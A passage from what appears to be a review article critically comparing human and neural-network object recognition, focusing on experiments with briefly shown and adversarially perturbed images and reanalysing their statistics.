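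The chatbot models received the labels together with the image, so they could check each label against the image. People in the timed task saw the labels only after the mask and had to rely on their memory of the image. The image-only networks could not use the labels while processing the image. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the chance to reconsider may have helped the vision-language models. They also mention simpler explanations, such as training on more images or more rotated objects. The 3D models were available online, so Gemini might have seen these objects in training.

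It is hard to tell whether the best of these models fails on the same images as people. GPT-4o did 18 percentage points worse on the images that EfficientNet had misclassified, a pattern similar to that of the image-only networks. The gap for Gemini 1.5 Flash was under 5 points, and hurried people showed no reliable gap. But Gemini made only about two errors on the rotated objects, too few for a useful comparison. Claude 3 Opus also had a small gap, but its accuracy was close to chance on both sets.

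### Layers, steps and response times

Some researchers have recently studied whether a network needs more processing for the images that people answer slowly. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, showed people and networks three pictures at a time. Two were of the same object from different angles, and the task was to pick out the third, which was of a different object. The data came from more than 300 people and about 25,000 trials.

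People scored 78.9% on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. VGGT, a network that had learned to work out depth and camera position from several views of a scene, scored 83.0% without any training on the task, but its difference from people was not statistically reliable. DINOv2, a strong network that had learned from separate images, scored 28.5%.

VGGT processes images in 24 successive layers. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues found the layer at which the answer read from VGGT became correct and stayed correct through the last layer. Trials that VGGT solved in later layers also took people longer, by about 31 ms per layer. The correlation between layer and people's response time was 0.80 after the researchers averaged the trials in groups.

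Averaging removes most of the variation between individual trials, which makes a relationship look tighter. Hard trials may also be slow for everyone. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for VGGT's confidence, the correlation, apparently calculated over single trials, fell to 0.16. This was still reliably above zero, but it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in response times.

The average response times in the groups ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. That is long enough for 11 to 14 average fixations, so people can look back and forth between the pictures. They also have to compare the objects, decide and press a key in that time. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that VGGT makes no such eye movements, and that the correlation may reflect shared difficulty instead of a shared method. The correlation provides little evidence about how people classify a picture that disappears after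 63 ms.

Experimenters can control response times more tightly by telling people when to answer. In *SATBench* (2022), people had to identify an object when a beep sounded, which was after 500 to 1,500 ms depending on the block of trials. The aim was to compare them with networks that can answer after fewer or more processing steps. But a deadline limits the time for the whole response, and even 500 ms is long enough for much more than the feedforward sweep.

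Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained small recurrent networks that could use up to five processing steps per image. Training penalised the use of later steps, which favoured using them only when they helped. The networks used more steps when part of an image was covered. They also tended to use more steps on images that people took longer to classify, although the networks were not trained on human data. This rank correlation was modest, at 0.30, or 0.26 after controlling for difficulty.

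Butkus and colleagues also calculated error consistency between networks trained with different numbers of layers and steps. Networks with few layers shared errors with one another that deeper networks did not make. The number of steps had little effect on which images a network got wrong. If vision worked in the same way, interrupting recurrent processing would not by itself make people err like a different kind of network. However, each network had been trained with the number of steps it used, whereas a mask interrupts a visual system that has learned to work without masks.

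## The 2018 experiment with adversarial images shown for 63 to 71 milliseconds

People's errors on difficult pictures mostly differ from those of networks, and showing the pictures for 40 ms did not clearly make the errors more alike. Elsayed and colleagues instead first made pictures that their networks were certain to misclassify, then showed them to people for 63 or 71 ms to check whether people's answers shifted toward the same errors.

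### Building the pictures

Since nobody can compute an attack against a brain, the researchers relied on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. A perturbation that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth than one made for a single network. There were also hints that such attacks might affect people. In the recorded talk *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) gives the example of a printed patch that makes networks classify an image as a toaster whatever else is in view. The patch ended up with something like a toaster's two slots. An attack that works on many networks may have to use features that people use too.

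The 2018 attack therefore targeted ten networks at once, all trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The networks came from two related families of convolutional network, Inception and ResNet, and gave the correct label, out of 1,000, for 71% to 80% of new photographs. For each picture, a program averaged the ten networks' log odds for the target label and adjusted the pixels to raise that average. In the supplement, the researchers show one picture of a cat that, in their view, looks more like a dog as the number of networks attacked grows from one to ten. They chose this picture because the cat already looked rather like a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment.

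Networks normally receive the whole picture equally sharp, unlike people, so the researchers added a layer that blurs it roughly as the eye does. For each pixel, the layer works out the angle θ between that pixel and the centre of the picture, as seen from the observer's chair:

θ = arctan(r / D)

Here r is the pixel's distance from the centre and D is 61 cm. The blur grows with θ up to a limit, at a rate based on measurements of macaque vision. The middle of each side of the picture lies about 7° from the centre. A person would not see fine detail there, and the layer stops the attack from relying on it.

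According to the paper's main text, all ten networks had this layer, but the supplement marks only five as trained with it. Perhaps the other five had it added only for the attack. The discrepancy may not matter much, because Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) could not detect a reliably strong benefit from the layer in their experiments for *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. All seven 2018 authors also worked on that paper.

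The researchers excluded photographs whose colour or brightness revealed the class, such as those of animals on large green lawns, which were nearly always dogs. They kept only photographs that all ten networks classified correctly, and only perturbed versions that all ten misclassified. They also compressed the brightness of every picture, including the clean ones, into the range from 40 to 215, so that adding or subtracting up to 40 units would not take it off the scale.

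### What each kind of picture rules out

Each session used only one of the three pairs of labels. There were four kinds of picture.

| Picture | Example with the labels "cat" and "dog" | ε | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | 0 | How often people err anyway |
| Perturbed | A cat with a perturbation aimed at "dog" | 32 | Whether the perturbation adds errors |
| Flipped control | A cat with its perturbation turned upside down | 32 | Whether any pattern of that strength adds as many errors |
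| Neither label right | An aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" or at "cat" | 40 | Whether the target affects which wrong answer people give |

People might do worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones only because the perturbed pictures are noisier. The flipped control tests this by adding the same pattern upside down, which keeps its strength and grain but means it no longer lines up with the picture. If people do worse with the pattern the right way up, how it lines up with the picture must matter.

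The flipped control can't show why the pattern's fit to the picture matters. A pattern that fits a cat could add dog features, such as a muzzle, or obscure cat features, such as whiskers. With only two buttons, either change would produce more presses of "dog". The fourth kind of picture helps separate these explanations because it shows something else, such as an aeroplane, which has no cat features to obscure.

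### Two networks outside the attack

The researchers first tested the pictures on two networks they had not used in the attack, a ResNet V2 50 and an Inception V3. The Inception V3's training had included adversarial images, which is a common way to make a network harder to fool.

| Network and labels | Clean: correct | Flipped: correct | Perturbed: correct | Perturbed: target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
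| ResNet, cat or dog | 99% | 93% | 9% | 87% |
| ResNet, spider or snake | 98% | 91% | 9% | 85% |
| ResNet, broccoli or cabbage | 96% | 85% | 13% | 57% |
| Inception, cat or dog | 99% | 95% | 6% | 89% |
| Inception, spider or snake | 99% | 92% | 7% | 87% |
| Inception, broccoli or cabbage | 100% | 94% | 17% | 74% |

The perturbations carried over well to the two test networks, which gave the target label to between 57% and 89% of the perturbed pictures. This test was slightly easier than it sounds, because the ten attacked networks included other copies of both designs. Those copies were trained or obtained separately, but two networks of the same design probably have more in common than a network and a person.

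Flipped perturbations produced the target label for at most 1.5% of pictures. Elsayed and colleagues describe this as changing the networks' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images, but that figure counts only changes to the target label. The networks' accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points lower on flipped pictures than on clean ones, so the flipped perturbations did cause errors, mostly towards other labels. Among the ten attacked networks, the five trained with the blurring layer classified every clean picture correctly but only 73% to 87% of the flipped ones. These errors make the flipped pictures a more useful control, because a pattern that did no damage could not test whether damage explains people's errors.

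### How many people did worse

Elsayed and colleagues show people's average accuracy in a bar chart but don't print the percentages. The supplement gives the number of people who did worse on perturbed pictures than on the other two kinds.

| Labels | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on flipped controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
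| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Average accuracy was reliably lower on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, but the difference from the flipped controls matters more. Elsayed and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand for cats and dogs and for the vegetables (p < 0.001), and one time in twenty for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

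The counts of people who did worse look less decisive. If turning the pattern upside down made no difference, each person would be equally likely to do better or worse, and chance would produce 22 or more out of 35 about 9% of the time, 16 or more out of 24 about 8% of the time, and 23 or more out of 32 about 1% of the time. These counts ignore how much worse each person did. But the published p values seem to come from averages over all trials, and a test based on those can treat hundreds of answers from one person as though they came from hundreds of people. The difference is in the same direction in all three pairs, which is reassuring, though most of the 38 people took part in more than one pair. I would trust the overall difference more than the p value for any single pair.

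When neither label was right, people chose the target label reliably more than half the time in all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for the vegetables. This result is the experiment's best evidence that the perturbations carried information about their targets that people could use.

The experiment has one possible weakness in how the researchers chose the pictures. They kept a picture if its perturbation fooled at least seven of the ten networks. A picture of a fox might meet that requirement more easily when the perturbation was designed to make networks answer "dog" than when it was designed to make them answer "cat". The pictures perturbed toward "dog" would then include more dog-like animals, and people would press "dog" more often for those even without a perturbation. The examples in the paper show the same picture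 perturbed toward each answer. If the researchers did this for every picture, the problem disappears, but they don't state that they did.

### Wrong buttons and similar animals

One of the three reviewers of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the buttons' meanings changed between sessions. Labels beside the buttons made this less likely, as did practice trials with longer exposures and feedback. Wrong presses also can't explain the main results. Because clean, flipped and perturbed pictures appear in random order, someone who mixes up the buttons will do so on all three kinds, which makes the differences between them smaller.

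Another reviewer suggested that people confused cats with dogs because the two look alike in a brief glimpse. This is a good explanation for the errors on clean pictures. It doesn't explain why people made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down, because cats look just as much like dogs in both conditions. It also doesn't explain why the target affected what people called an aeroplane. The effect on pictures without a right answer was strongest for spiders and snakes, which few people would say look alike.

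The objection limits how widely the result applies. The 2018 experiment gives no reason to think that briefly seeing a perturbed image of a cat would make anyone report a truck.

### Fast and slow answers

On images with no correct answer, people responded fastest with spiders and snakes, slower with cats and dogs, and slowest with vegetables. The perturbations also influenced their choices most with spiders and snakes and least with vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between response time and the size of the effect, and suggest that people were more confident in their answers where the perturbation worked better.

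That correlation is based on three points, one for each pair of labels. With three points, the order from fastest to slowest answers would match the order from strongest to weakest effect by chance one time in six. The reported p value is much smaller (below 0.01) because the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, but nobody had a reason to predict a straight line. The pairs also used different pictures and partly different people, and either difference could affect both speed and choice.

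The researchers also sorted the answers within each pair by speed and found that faster answers favoured the target more. This is better evidence, but it is uneven. In the slides of a talk on the experiment, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) report p values of 0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 for four of the comparisons in this analysis.

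On pictures that did have a right answer, perturbations seemed to slow people down instead, although only two of the comparisons were statistically reliable. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that this apparent contradiction arises because features of the true animal compete with those of the target. The diffusion model makes the same prediction. An aeroplane gives little evidence for either label, so a perturbation towards "dog" brings the total to a boundary sooner. A cat already gives evidence for "cat", which the same perturbation partly cancels, so the total takes longer to reach a boundary.

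Hiding part of the cat would also weaken the evidence and slow people down. The slower answers could therefore result from competition, or from the perturbation merely making the cat harder to see.

### The same people again in 2023

The paper by Veerabadran and colleagues opens with an experiment in which 38 people classified briefly shown pictures. Of these people, 35 classified cats and dogs, 24 spiders and snakes, and 32 broccoli and cabbage. The paper's data statement confirms that this is the 2018 experiment, not a replication, so it adds no new people to the evidence. The paper does add that the researchers recruited all 38 from their own institute, though none had worked on the team's projects.

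According to the reanalysis, people made between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors on perturbed pictures than on flipped controls, averaged over the three pairs (95% confidence interval). The test behind this figure appears to treat the 91 scores as independent, although they came from only 38 people. The effect is probably still real in this group, because even if each person's second and third scores added no information, the test statistic would fall from about 4.5 to about 2.9, which would still be unlikely by chance.

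Veerabadran and colleagues interpret these errors more cautiously than the 2018 paper did. Their reanalysis leaves out the pictures that had no right answer, and they point out that the remaining results can't show whether a perturbed picture of a cat looked like a dog in particular. They also acknowledge that the pattern may have covered the parts of the picture that people needed to classify it.

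### Whether the effect depends on a short exposure

The 2018 paper limits its claim to "time-limited humans", and according to the slides, the effect mostly vanishes when people look for longer. The evidence for this contrast is thin, and in the published paper it consists of responses to one picture, a spider with a perturbation aimed at "snake". Of the six people who saw it briefly, four called it a snake, as did one of the four who briefly saw the clean version. In an email survey after the experiment, none of 13 people called the perturbed version a snake.

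The researchers picked this picture because it had fooled people, so it would probably have fooled a smaller share of people on a second showing, whatever the exposure time. If every perturbed picture had a 30% chance of fooling each viewer, about 7% of those shown to six people would fool four or more by chance. In a more striking example, which they also selected for its result, all seven people who glimpsed a perturbed picture of a dog called it a cat, compared with two out of seven for the clean picture and one out of six for the flipped control.

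One reviewer suggested measuring how people's performance changes with the time limit. The experiment could not show this because every session used an exposure of 63 or 71 ms. A proper test would use many pictures and several exposure durations. The reviewer also took "time-limited" to mean 2.2 to 2.5 seconds for looking at the picture and answering, which confuses the time allowed for the answer with the exposure duration.

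Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people recruited online a version of the cat-or-dog task with no time limit. The participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls wrong. Most of their answers on the perturbed pictures were therefore right, which supports the 2018 researchers' view that the perturbations had not turned most of the cats into dogs. But even without a time limit, the error rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for perturbed pictures than for controls.

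When errors are rare, the same shift in the evidence adds fewer percentage points to the error rate. Without a time limit, errors rose from 8.9% to 13.5%, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.24 standard deviations by the formula for an unbiased two-label choice. In the timed experiment, the middle of the range is an increase of 6.5 points. Neither paper reports the error rate on the flipped controls, but if it was between 10% and 30%, that increase corresponds to a shift of 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations. The perturbations may therefore have moved the evidence about as far without a time limit as with one.

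This comparison is rough because the untimed figure covers only cats and dogs, the timed one averages over three pairs, and the people and screens were different. If some of the untimed errors were lapses, which seems likely in an online task, the untimed shift was larger than 0.24. The estimate does not support the idea that people are susceptible only when rushed.

Veerabadran and colleagues take the untimed result to mean that hidden detail may explain part of the timed effect. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog even with unlimited time may be unable to see the details that distinguish them. On this account, a flipped perturbation causes fewer errors because it hides something else. The typical changes listed in the 2018 paper partly fit this explanation. The perturbations often broke up the edges of objects, which could hide detail, but they also strengthened some edges, altered textures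 and used dark areas, where small changes are easier to see.

The timed and untimed differences are about the same size, so if hidden detail explains all of the untimed difference, it could also explain all of the timed one. The case for a shared response to the target would then depend on the aeroplanes. The untimed difference might instead be a real pull towards the target that persists in long viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues found such a pull in later experiments, in which people compared pairs of pictures at their own pace.

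A different control would help to decide between these accounts. The researchers could aim a perturbation at "truck", add it to an image of a cat without flipping it, and ask people to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation would fit the image but would not be aimed at "dog". If people made as many errors as they do with a perturbation aimed at "dog", the better explanation would be that perturbations hide detail in the image.

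Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people resist the perturbations when they look for longer because feedback and deliberate thought have time to correct a first impression. An exposure of 63 ms probably doesn't exclude feedback, so the experiment can't test this idea with a single exposure time. An experiment with several exposure times could test it, because if feedback corrects the error, longer viewing should reduce the shift in the evidence as well as the number of errors.

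### How close the result brings people to networks

The perturbations affected networks far more than people. From flipped to perturbed pictures, error rates rose by 72 to 89 percentage points for the two networks not used to create the perturbations, and by 4 to 9 points for people. Elsayed says in his talk that changes of less than 8 brightness units are usually enough to fool networks, whereas this experiment used 32. The slides describe people as much more robust than the networks even at these exposures.

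Elsayed nevertheless concludes that people and a group of networks draw the boundary between categories in surprisingly similar places. That seems too strong to me. The aeroplane results suggest that people and networks respond to something in the perturbations, and in the same direction. But whenever someone pressed "cat" for a perturbed cat that the networks labelled "dog", the person and the networks put the same picture on opposite sides of the boundary.

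The 2018 paper also raises the possibility that similar methods could make a face look more trustworthy in a news report or a political advertisement. The experiment offers little support for that, because it did not test judgements of faces. People also saw the images only briefly, and the changes to the images were large enough to notice but shifted choices between two labels by only a modest amount.

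The experiment also can't show whether people and networks find the same pictures misleading. Error consistency (κ), the measure that Geirhos and colleagues used, doesn't work on these perturbed pictures because the researchers kept only those that fooled all ten networks. A network that fails on every picture agrees with a person as often as that person errs. This is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is zero whatever the person does. Testing whether the same pictures mislead both would require perturbed pictures that fool only some networks, with enough viewers for each picture to show which ones mislead people most.

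## Adversarial images judged without a time limit

People who classified altered cats and dogs with no time limit still made more errors than they did on the flipped controls. The pattern may have biased them towards the target label, or it may only have hidden details they needed. To avoid this ambiguity, Veerabadran and colleagues ran four further experiments in which they showed two versions of one picture side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person chose.

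People who have time to look at a photograph of an omelette will call it an omelette, even if it contains a faint hint of a cat. But when they have to choose between two versions of the same photograph, recognising the omelette doesn't help, and a faint hint might influence their choice. The researchers could therefore use much weaker perturbations than in 2018, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 units instead of 32 or 40.

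### What each pair of pictures controls for

Experiments 2, 3 and 4 each had 389 to 396 participants, recruited online, who each made 104 choices. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, such as picking the more cat-like of an unaltered dog and a cat. The researchers excluded people who failed one check, or two in Experiment 4. The perturbations came from an attack on six networks at once. The researchers designed them to survive rotation, shrinking and shifting, because people at home sit at different distances and angles from their screens.

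The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four strengths. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Two versions of the same picture | Choices that followed the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to look more cat-like to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less cat-like | 53–55% |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% |
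| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since both pictures show a cat. The experiment's weakness is that a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it.

Like the flipped control in the 2018 study, the mirrored pattern in Experiment 3 makes sharpening and blurring less likely explanations for people's choices. The fitted pattern could still be easier to see than the mirrored one, and people might choose whichever picture looks more distorted. In a separate check, the fitted versions did look more distorted, but the researchers found that this did not explain people's choices.

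Experiment 4 gives the best evidence because people answered two questions about the same pair of pictures. In some blocks they had to choose the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always prefers the cleaner picture, or the more damaged one, will follow the perturbation for one question and go against it for the other, and so average 50%. People can score above 50% only if their choices depend on the question. Hidden detail is also an unlikely explanation, as it was for the aeroplanes in 2018.

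However, all four pairs of labels in Experiment 4 paired an animal with a man-made object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. A person could pick the image with softer curves for "cat" and the one with straighter lines for "truck" without noticing anything specific to cats. Pairing "cat" with "dog" would be a harder test. The researchers asked people for their own judgement, but also mentioned a plan to compare the answers with a machine's, so some people may have tried to guess which label a machine would choose.

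### How closely people follow the networks

The bias grew with the strength of the perturbation in all three experiments and was already reliable at ε = 2. In Experiment 4, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that strength. If each strength had the same number of trials, they must have followed it on about 57% of trials across the other three strengths to reach the overall average.

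Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether the pairs that swayed people most were those that most swayed a network the researchers had not attacked. The rank correlations were low (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4), but the test statistics imply that only about 24 people judged each pair. With so few answers, a pair's score can easily be off by 10 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relationship.

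The result does not seem to come from a few unusual pictures. In Experiment 4, the bias was spread fairly evenly around its average in almost all conditions, and people were not detectably more sensitive to perturbations that changed the picture more visibly.

When people instead classified one perturbed picture at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. The perturbation could therefore influence which omelette people thought looked more like a cat, even though they generally still recognized the pictures as omelettes.

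### How large the difference is

Veerabadran and colleagues compare the 52% at ε = 2 with the 85.3% scored by a network that was not used to create the perturbations, presumably at the same strength. If a person judged 24 pairs at ε = 2, their choices would match the perturbation 12 times on average if they guessed, and 12.5 times if they scored 52%. That difference is too small to detect in one person's answers, but it shows up in the average of 389 people.

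The formula for an unbiased two-image choice converts both scores to d′:

people: √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

network: √2 × z(0.853) ≈ 1.5

By this measure, the network is about twenty times as sensitive to the perturbation as people are. The √2 cancels in the ratio, so the ratio would be the same in a task where that factor doesn't apply.

The conversion assumes that the evidence from both pictures varies in a bell-shaped curve with the same spread, and that nobody favours the left or right picture. It also treats a network's noise as equivalent to a person's. A network always gives the same answer to the same pair, so its noise is only the variation between pairs. A person's noise also includes moment-to-moment changes in attention and in what they notice. The twentyfold gap therefore measures how reliably the perturbation decides the choice, not how much stronger the network's evidence for a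 cat in the omelette is.

Inattention lowers the human score as well. If people ignore the pictures and guess on a share λ of trials, and follow the perturbation with probability p on the rest, then

observed share = (1 − λ)p + λ/2

Veerabadran and colleagues are right to call inattention a minor factor. If people lapse on 10% of trials, an observed score of 52% means that they followed the perturbation on 52.2% of the trials they attended to, which raises d′ only to 0.08. For lapses to hide a true score of 85.3%, people would have had to ignore about 94% of the trials, and someone that inattentive would pass the checks in Experiment 4 only about one time in 20.

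Experiment 4 can be roughly compared with the timed experiment. Its score of 57% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25. This is the distance between an omelette pushed towards "cat" and the same omelette pushed towards "truck", so each push contributes about half of it. The 2018 perturbations, which were two to eight times stronger, probably moved the evidence by 0.18 to 0.31. The numbers aren't strictly equivalent, because comparing two versions of one picture removes some of the noise that affects single pictures. But there is no sign in them that the effect disappears when people can look for as long as they like.

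### Perturbations with stronger edges

Experiment 5 compared perturbations made with convolutional networks and with transformers, both at ε = 16 and targeting the same label. When 396 people chose which picture looked more like the target, they picked the transformers' versions more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people were slightly more likely to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges. The transformers' perturbations did not differ detectably from the convolutional networks' in brightness or contrast. In a version of Experiment 4, the researchers tested the two kinds of network separately. People followed the perturbation on 51.5% of trials with convolutional networks and 52.5% with transformers, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

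Convolutional networks have a structure loosely modelled on the visual cortex, and transformers do not. Since perturbations made with transformers influenced people at least as much as those made with convolutional networks, Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the shared sensitivity comes from patterns in natural images that people and networks both learn. This is plausible, but a perturbation that follows the edges of an object may also be easier to see.

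### Guessing what a network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people how they thought a machine had classified images. Many were fooling images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object. One was a golden blob that a network labelled a bagel. In most of the eight experiments, people saw a pattern with several labels and had to guess which one the machine had assigned. The image stayed visible until they answered. The researchers excluded anyone whose typical response took less than a second, so the judgements were not made at a glance.

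People picked the network's label 74% of the time when the alternative was a label taken at random from another image. Zhou and Firestone reported most of their other results as the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, and these shares were 81% or more.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data by calculating how often people agreed with the network on average. This measure gives a very different impression of the same answers than the original one.

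| Images and task | Options | People who agreed more often than chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
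| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses will agree with the network on about one image. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

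Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. One pattern that the network labeled a chain-link fence did look like one, and many people chose that label. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. For at least three-quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's.

### When the alternatives become harder

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features, such as colour, to rule out unlikely labels. A network had classified one image, a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. People might well choose "volcano" over a random label such as "penguin", but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" also fit an orange curve.

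Two hundred people saw ten of the fooling images and chose one of four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the other three shared visible features with the pattern, people chose the network's label only 28.5% of the time. The network had been over 99% confident in its label with 999 alternatives available.

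People's agreement with the network depended as much on the choice of images as on the choice of labels. In a second experiment, one group saw the patterns that other people had rated most like the object the network identified, and another group saw those rated least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets. People agreed with it more often than chance on the first set and less often than chance on the second.

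A third experiment compared images made to fool a network trained on photographs with images made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. People agreed with the networks about 26% of the time for the first kind and close to the 10% expected from guessing for the second. For the fourth experiment, the researchers generated new static-like patterns with a standard attack and asked people to choose the one that matched a given label. People did no better than chance, and no image produced reliable agreement.

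People might agree with networks more often on images that fool many networks, since these are less likely to exploit a quirk of one network. The fifth experiment tested this with 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern.

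In the peer review published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, one reviewer, evidently Firestone himself, defended the 2019 experiments. He said they were meant to test an earlier claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which even low average agreement can refute if it is reliably above chance. He compared this to the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is wrong if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose very little. He also pointed out that Dujmović and colleagues had picked competing labels that looked right to them, so it was unsurprising that other people chose them too.

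The reanalysis supports him on the narrower claim, because average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments. But people need to see only a vague resemblance to a volcano to choose "volcano" over "penguin". The results with competing labels show that people often cannot single out a volcano from the pattern, whereas the network can. High agreement when the alternative label is random is therefore weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in the same way.

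Zhou and Firestone doubted that people recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and they suggested that people judged the fooling images in a similar way. A network must pick a label, so it cannot mark an image as only looking like a dog. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered picture of a panda.

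If people can't see a change as small as the one in that picture, the limits of their eyesight could explain why it doesn't fool them, and the experiment would reveal little about how they recognise objects. Firestone makes the same argument about the new static-like patterns. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an attacker alters an object's colour or pose, changes that people can see.

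### Networks trained to resist attack

The results so far suggest that adversarial images only weakly influence people who have plenty of time. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far stronger effect when they built the perturbations with networks trained to resist attack. These networks have learned to label adversarial images correctly, so they can't rely on fine patterns that a tiny change would reverse. An attack on them probably has to change larger features that people also use, such as the shape of a head.

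In the experiment, 119 people recruited online saw each picture for 200 ms with no mask. After a 200 ms blank screen, they chose from nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" and "crab", with no time limit. Each picture was about 6° wide, so nearly all of it fell in the sharp centre of vision, unlike the much larger pictures in the 2018 experiment.

Some perturbations were designed to cause any wrong answer. At the main strength tested, people chose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. Other perturbations were designed to make people choose a particular label, and they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same strength from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's labels, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal.

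The method also worked on other starting pictures. People chose the target label 55% of the time when it started from photographs collected from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from random noise.

Gaziv and colleagues corrected these figures for lapses, when people answer at random. They estimated each person's lapse rate from errors on trials showing a blue circle or triangle, which nobody paying attention should get wrong. With nine labels and a lapse rate of 10%, for example, an observed 55% would become about 60%.

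These perturbations were small by one measure but not by another. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. They squared the change to every colour value, added up the squares and took the square root. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, their limit was

√(sum of squared changes) ≤ 30

A typical pair of unrelated photographs is about 130 apart on this measure. The pictures contained 150,528 colour values, so a total of 30 means a typical change of about 20 per value on the scale from 0 to 255, though some values could change by much more. The perturbations at ε = 2 in Experiment 4 were roughly a tenth as large or less, so the tiny bias they produced doesn't conflict with the near-total disruption found by Gaziv and colleagues.

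Perturbation strength alone can't explain the disruption, because perturbations from ordinary networks had almost no effect at the same strength limit. People were somewhat harder to fool than the robust networks, and perturbations had to be about twice as strong to make them err as often.

### Does a longer look help?

In follow-up tests, Gaziv and colleagues varied the exposure between 100 and 800 ms and found that it made little difference. At 800 ms, nearly three times as long as an average fixation, people had time to move their eyes and check a doubtful detail. If feedback corrected such mistakes, people should have made fewer errors with the longer exposures.

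Even the 100 ms exposure probably left time for feedback, because no mask followed it, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a mask. A masked exposure of 63 ms might still produce additional errors that a longer look would correct.

People may also have been accurately reporting what the altered pictures looked like. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. If the perturbation gave a frog the face of a dog, people who looked longer would still have no reason to answer "frog".

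*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar result with a limit of ε = 8. Fort attacked a system that combines answers from many layers of a network and several resolutions of the picture to resist adversarial images. He then showed two of the altered pictures to a lecture audience and offered a few possible labels. Most people made the same mistakes as the system, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain.

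Fort's demonstration suggests that a change of 8 units can alter what a person sees, contrary to the usual assumption in robustness benchmarks. But he selected the two pictures, gave no count of the answers and offered the audience only a few labels. Dujmović and colleagues found that a short list of labels can greatly increase agreement.

### Images on the border between two labels

Researchers can also look for images on which people disagree with one another. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that lay on the border between two labels for networks. One method steered an image generator towards images that one network would classify as a 3, for instance, and another as a 7. A second method aimed for images that a single network would give equal probabilities of being either digit. After exclusions,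 246 people labelled 19,943 of these images, choosing from all ten digits.

For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about more than half of the images, but only about six people labelled each one, so a single mistaken key press was enough to count as disagreement.

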